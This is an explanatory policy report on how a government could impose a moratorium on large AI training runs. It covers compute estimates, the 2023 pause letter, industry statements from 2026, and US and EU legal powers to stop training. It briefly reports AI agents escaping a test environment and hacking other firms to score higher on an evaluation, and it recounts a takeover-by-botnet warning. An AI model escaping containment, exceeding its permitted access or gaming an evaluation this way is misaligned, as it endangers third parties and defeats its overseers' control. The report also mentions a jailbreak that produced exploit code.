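# How a government could impose a moratorium on large AI training runs, and who should set its technical limits

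## What is a government moratorium on large training runs, and who has asked for one?

A government moratorium on large training runs is a temporary legal ban on training AI systems above a set limit. It applies to every developer in the country and lasts until a given date or until developers meet some condition. No government has imposed one so far. An open letter brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023. Interest faded, then returned in the summer of 2026 after AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and hacked other firms. Since then, company heads, more than a thousand of their employees, members of Congress and the US president have taken positions on slowing AI down, though they often mean different things by it.

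### Why the largest runs take tens of thousands of chips

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the model text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts.

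The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition on a computer. (A FLOP counts work done. Speed is FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up.) For pretraining there is a handy rule of thumb. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the guess and about four more to work out the corrections, so

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

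Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An AI chip of the kind that came into wide use around 2023 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, but a real run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that because chips spend time waiting for data. At that rate, a single chip would need about 7,000 years to finish the run, and 30,000 chips would need about three months. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centres with very fast links between them and enough power and cooling to run them.

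Few companies can pay for a large training run. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build something at or near the frontier, and that China now had one such company. Other Chinese developers have since released strong models, but the number of companies is still small. Frontier models also still depend on hardware. Anthropic calls compute, meaning computing power, "the most important ingredient" of these models. A moratorium is thinkable because a government would have to monitor only a few companies and some very large data centers.

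### Four measures that people confuse

News reports use "pause", "ban" and "moratorium" for at least four different things.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training moratorium | Every developer | Any training run above the limit | A date or a condition in the law |
| Stop order | One developer | A particular training run, release or internal use | The developer meets the restart conditions |
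| Training licence | Every developer above the limit | Training without prior permission | Nothing; permission comes case by case |
| Data-centre freeze | Builders of data centres | New construction | New federal rules |

A moratorium applies to careful and careless developers alike, without a finding against any of them, whereas a stop order needs a reason specific to the developer. For example, the Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN explains in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Making every developer stop is a moratorium's main drawback and also its main attraction, because nobody can get ahead of a rival by ignoring the danger.

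Under a licence, a developer that satisfies the licensing body may go ahead. But if a licensing law takes effect before any agency is ready to issue licences, it acts as a moratorium until one is. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would work in roughly this way. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

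The data-centre freeze differs from the other proposals because it regulates buildings. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*, it would immediately halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress establishes safeguards, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. Besides runaway AI, its sponsors cite electricity bills, water, lost jobs, surveillance and sexual deepfakes. More than 200 advocacy groups have urged federal leaders to intervene. In July, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for such a freeze was "going mainstream" among Democrats.

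A freeze on data centre construction is a slow and indirect way to stop dangerous training. Every existing chip could keep running, so a developer with a finished data centre could begin its largest run ever the day after the law took effect. The freeze would limit training over several years, since each generation of models has needed more computing power than the last. It would also block new data centres whose owners only want to run existing models for customers. Amodei has a different complaint. In a policy essay that Axios covered in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called public opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxieties about AI.

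### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known request for a training moratorium is still the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its letter called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", but it did not name a law or agency that could impose one.

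The letter also did not say how to tell whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. The institute addressed this a few days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The FAQ also argued that other countries would not catch up, because only a very small pool of actors could train at this level and six months was too short for anyone else to reach them. That argument works only for a short pause, and the FAQ conceded that the reforms it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

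The letter said that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", yet it gave the technical work of the pause to the laboratories, which were to develop shared safety protocols jointly with independent experts. Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols, and systems that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments were to create new regulatory authorities, track large pools of computing power and set liability rules. The laboratories' role can be reconciled with the warning about tech leaders if companies supply technical knowledge and the public decides how much risk to accept, but the letter did not say who would have the last word if the laboratories and the experts disagreed.

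The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not initially comment on it. That same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But the laboratories kept training larger models, and no government intervened.

Some critics thought a government should not attempt a moratorium. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that no US agency had clear authority to order one, that officials could hardly detect a violation without a whistleblower, and that nobody could say where to set the limit or what should happen when the six months ended. It also argued that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI while foreign competitors continued training. Many of these objections still need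 an answer. The one about detection assumes that computing power is "readily accessible", which is true of a few hundred chips but much less true of thirty thousand running together for three months.

Amodei later objected that a pause in 2023 would have provided extra time but no good way to use it. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so there was little misbehaviour to study.

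The Future of Life Institute has since made stronger demands. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on AI licensing, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the March 2023 pause letter.

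### The employees ask for brakes

By 2026 the companies had changed how they talked about a slowdown. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. OpenAI later disclosed that in July its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman afterwards said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

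That headline refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but any that slows alone loses its position and does little to reduce the danger, so each keeps going. On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 names on its website. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

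The signatories ask for the means to slow AI development, without asking anyone to use them. They include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, and they disagree on what should come next, The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. OpenAI said in a statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

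### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which made progress drastically faster from about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets nobody had assigned to them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He offers no calculation for that forecast, but the incident behind it did happen, and he adds that milder ones had occurred at other companies, including his own.

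Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators from outside the company and give them nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and he wants developers to spend that time on alignment, which means making models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend.

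Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed, though Musk added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would let development continue much as before. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation that included an unreleased model, so delaying public release would not have prevented it.

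President Trump refused. WLRN reported that on 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times saw an attempt to hold the country back through technological barriers and a regulatory monopoly. Amodei had given the newspaper some basis for that view, since he also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

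Other critics shared the concern but distrusted the company raising it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

People who want a ban consider pacing insufficient. The bill Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently prohibit superintelligence, in addition to imposing the temporary pause. Some employees of AI companies backed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which improves the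 chances of some AI law, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions, as The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Amodei does not want a moratorium either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his disagreement with the campaigners is mostly about China and enforcement. If not, they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely, which no treaty would settle.

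The same November essay calls for legislation, a point on which the two leading companies disagree. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed capability limits that the laboratories would agree among themselves. Amodei proposed that public agencies or licensed third parties test models and have the power to block their training or deployment. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the disagreement as being over whether the laboratories or the law should decide, and notes that OpenAI's essay doesn't say who would verify the limits or what would happen if a laboratory broke them.

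To impose a moratorium, a government would need legal authority, a rule that developers cannot easily dodge, a way to catch violations and a way to let training resume. It would also have to decide whether the technical limits in that rule should be written by a public agency, by the companies together with independent experts, or by private bodies that the state licenses.

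## Can the US government already order a stop?

The US government probably cannot order a stop that covers training by every American developer. In 2023, Brookings saw no clear authority for one and predicted an immediate court challenge to any attempt. Congress has not provided that authority since. According to the law firm Buchanan, the only AI bill the current Congress had passed by August 2026 dealt with deepfakes and "revenge porn". Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company was switching off its two most capable models worldwide. The government can evidently do more than Brookings expected, although cutting off access to a finished model is different from stopping a training run.

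*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is the fullest survey of the statutes. It examines whether any federal law could help the government track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models, and its short answer is "no". The memo covers eleven groups of laws, including several it describes as unlikely to be used by any president. Because it deliberately errs on the side of including too much, its negative answer carries some weight.

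### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry in the interest of "national defense". Congress has broadened that term over the years, and the statutory definition, which the Mercatus Center sets out, now covers energy, homeland security, space and emergency preparedness as well as military production. A president could plausibly argue that it also covers dangerous AI, but it is less clear what he could then order.

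Section 705 of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden relied on it in his executive order of October 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explained. The order required companies building very large models to tell the government about their training runs, cybersecurity and safety test results. It did not let officials refuse a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

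Title I goes further. It lets the government require companies to fulfill its contracts first, and appears to let the president allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary. LawAI described two ways to use these powers to restrict training. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that failed them to put other work first. LawAI called this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the law. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic, officials used the priority power to speed up production of masks and ventilators.

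Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act is meant to promote production, not restrict it. A LawAI analysis describes that argument as legally dubious. The argument does look weak against a rule that only requires reporting, but it is much stronger against an order whose whole purpose is to prevent production.

Section 708 may be the part of the act most useful for a slowdown. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI's examples include an agreement to pause the growth of training runs or set its pace. That is close to the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would agree on limits with government help. But a company that declined to sign could keep training, so the result would fall short of a moratorium.

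It is unclear how much of the act is still in force. Congress last gave it a long renewal in 2019, which expired in September 2025, so the use of Title I now depends on what Congress has renewed since. Section 708 is exempt from the sunset clause. Officials seem to regard the act as usable. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using it to press Nvidia's board to reinstate the company's chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. One unnamed official suggested that the government could force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. In principle, the government could limit AI training in a similar way, by filling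 a developer's data centres with priority work so that less computing capacity is left for training.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, is the basis of most American sanctions. It lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency, but only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad and the transaction involves a foreign country or national. This gives him very little authority over an American company training a model in Texas on its own chips. A determined government lawyer could point to the company's foreign shareholders or customers, but that would justify blocking a share sale or a subscription, not the training run.

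LawAI thought the act could allow a partial measure, such as requiring American laboratories to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. Even this might conflict with the act's exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free flow of ideas across borders. It is unclear whether a model's weights (its trained parameters) fall under that exception.

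The Supreme Court has since made it harder to read broad powers into the act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, it held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs on them. The ruling does not affect the express power to prohibit foreign transactions, so it would not by itself defeat a ban on foreign access to a model. But the majority refused to infer a sweeping power from a general verb that no earlier president had used that way, and a ban on domestic training would require a reading even further from the act's text than tariffs did.

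An older emergency law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. LawAI thought the definition could arguably cover the computers in a data centre, but the text is about radio stations and navigational aids. LawAI also reports that no president has ever used the power. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, dismissed both this law and IEEPA as grounds for making developers submit models for government vetting, a much milder demand than a moratorium.

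### Consumer protection and government contracts

The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The commission has used this power against companies with poor data security, and those cases usually ended in settlements that required outside audits. In a few cases it made companies delete models they had built from illegally collected data, which is a precedent for a federal agency ordering a trained model destroyed.

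But it's a poor precedent for a moratorium. The commission proceeds case by case against companies that have done something wrong, and a model still in training hasn't reached any consumer. Brookings also pointed out the irony of an agency meant to protect competition ordering every competitor to stop and restart together. LawAI considered the commission's powers a stopgap at best.

Alternatively, a president can probably order agencies to put AI safety conditions into federal contracts, and LawAI expected courts to uphold them. A developer could avoid these conditions by giving up federal business. To close that loophole, LawAI suggested forbidding contractors to deal with companies that ignored the conditions. It called this restriction novel but likely to survive in court.

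The Trump administration tried something similar in early 2026, for other reasons. After a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In April an appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the litigation. The court saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. In August District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

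Lin wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A contract clause that applied equally to every developer would avoid the charge of retaliation, but it would still need supporting evidence. A judge blocked the Interior Department's 2010 ban on deepwater drilling because its evidence was inadequate. The case also shows that a company can win and still spend months under the government's order.

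### The order of 12 June 2026

Export-control law is the only existing power that the government has used to take a frontier model out of service. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, which restrict what Americans may send abroad. The rules also cover releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. In August 2022 BIS used one to make Nvidia seek licences for sending certain chips to China and Russia.

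On 2 June 2026, ten days before the administration used this power on Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can study the models' hacking abilities and other national-security risks. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the order expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. The order also does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

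Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the government.

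Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company announced that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Legally, the directive was a licence requirement that barred Anthropic from providing the models to any foreign person anywhere without a licence. HSF Kramer puts the time to comply at 90 minutes, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives roughly the same figure. Anthropic mentioned no deadline and said only that the order took effect immediately.

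The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic turned both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian visiting Ohio. Anthropic left its older models running.

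Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. It found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its technical claim is easy to check. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether other public models had the same capability, what evidence the department had used, and who could decide to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that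 the law did not require one.

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says this classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day.

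The order covered access to two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic to train anything, and the company trained the classifier as part of its effort to get the order lifted.

Still, the threat of another such letter gives the government influence that no statute spells out. At the administration's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, and HSF Kramer doubts that a review with this threat behind it is really voluntary. A president could use the same pressure to ask for a delay in training, but that pressure would depend on the companies' fear of him, be hard to apply evenly and end when he changed his mind. By autumn the administration was moving away from compulsion. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on what he called "self-policing", according to Crowell &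 Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the worry about diversion some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

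The harder problem is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national. A person who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or code. BIS told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it.

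Commerce could reply that access also leaks technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak. In a similar case, export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the government's legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He has also suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item, but the June letter named the models and not their answers.

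Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export-control statute and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The case was hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the suit began, which left the judge little to cancel.

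Export law applies more clearly to the weights themselves. The Harvard essay concludes that giving them to a foreign national probably is a release. BIS could therefore try to bar a developer's foreign researchers from handling a new model's weights, which would slow down a laboratory that depends on them. This is the closest export controls come to restricting training. Citizens and permanent residents could continue the run, because work that stays among them inside the United States is not an export.

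### What the Constitution allows

A new statute could cure the lack of authority. It would still face constitutional objections, and some of these are more serious than others.

The First Amendment protects the right to receive information, so Brookings sees a "good (though untested)" free speech argument that a company may train a model on any data it lawfully holds. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where it treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech.

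*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write but not model weights. The argument starts from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. The courts treated his source code as expression because people read it to exchange ideas. That reasoning does not extend to code that only instructs a machine, and weights fall into this category because no human can read them. The ruling never became binding precedent, so a court could still decide otherwise.

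Another advantage of a compute threshold is that it applies regardless of what the data are about or what the model might later write. Courts usually uphold such a rule if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more expression than necessary. A government would have a good chance of passing this test if it could explain why runs above its limit are dangerous.

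A moratorium would be harder to defend in court if it tried to stop people sharing methods. An order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research as secret would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect a licensing system for training and release to fare better, even if a court decides that models are speech, because its procedures would give developers enough legal protection. A legislator worried about lawsuits would therefore restrict computing but not publication. Leaving publication unrestricted would reduce safety, because better methods let developers do more with the computing they are still allowed.

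Two recent lines of Supreme Court decisions matter more for an order issued under old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of vast economic and political significance. Halting the largest runs of an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres would surely qualify. The doctrine is a serious obstacle to ordering a halt under the Defense Production Act or the Federal Trade Commission Act, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation. The government's best answer is that the order concerns national security, where Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued the doctrine should not apply. But three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case applied it to an emergency statute.

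The other change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended judges' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean, though they may still give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently. That would hurt Commerce in a dispute like Legion's, because it had consistently held that remote access is not an export. Congress should therefore write a moratorium's central terms into the law and expressly give an agency the power to adjust the numbers, because an agency that has to stretch an old definition each time developers change their methods would probably lose in court eventually.

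Neither doctrine prevents Congress from imposing a moratorium. Training large models is commercial activity on a national scale, so regulating it is well within Congress's power over interstate commerce. Mark and Scher do think ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI in practice. They also recommend that a licensing law specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to train, because a developer that already has that entitlement has a stronger claim to notice and a hearing before losing it.

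The remaining question is whether the government would have to compensate developers. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for property it takes, and a developer with a hundred thousand idle chips would certainly ask for payment. When a rule restricts the use of property without seizing it, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Owners of AI chips would have a weaker case than those landowners in one respect, because they could still rent the chips out or run existing models for customers. Their claim would be stronger if the ban had no end date or targeted a single company. A successful claim would normally bring compensation and leave the moratorium in place.

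### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has the explicit statutory power that American agencies lack, but only over models on the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also demand measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before requiring any measure, it may open a dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

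The European Commission has little power over training. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could keep a finished model out of Europe but could not halt the training run that produced it, even if the run took place in Europe. A developer that expected to lose the European market might decide against an expensive run, but that would be its own commercial choice. The Commission comes closest to controlling training when it requires a provider to fix a dangerous model already on sale, which might well involve training the model further.

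## What stopping powers would the proposed US laws create?

Several bills before Congress would let a federal official stop an AI developer, and one would stop every developer at once. Most would require the official to find that a disaster is close or that something has already gone wrong, and there will rarely be grounds for either finding while a model is still being trained. Powers that depend on such findings would let the government act against a dangerous product, and perhaps a dangerous laboratory, but not impose a moratorium.

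The two most detailed proposals are bipartisan House bills from July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a particular model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security have a system shut down after an incident. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025), from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their largest models for government testing. The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar includes a temporary pause.

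| Bill | Who may order a stop | On what finding | Does it reach training? | Must a judge approve first? | How long it lasts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes, and internal use | No | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A serious incident has already happened | Not clearly | No | No time limit | Up to $20 million a day |
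| Sanders and Casar | Nobody needs to; the law itself forbids the activity | None | Yes | No | The pause lasts until a new agency has rules; the ban is permanent | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Nobody needs to; the law forbids release without testing | The developer has not taken part in testing | No | No | Until the developer takes part | At least $1 million a day |

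### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The 500-billion-parameter example from earlier, at 9 × 10^25 operations, would fall just below this threshold. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a covered model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

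The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

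The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the department must show "adequate evidence" for the order to a hearing officer, whom the secretary may choose.

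A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the stop, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written statement of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. One provisional and one final order could stop a run for 135 days, longer than the three months a large run might take.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Filing the suit would not suspend the order.

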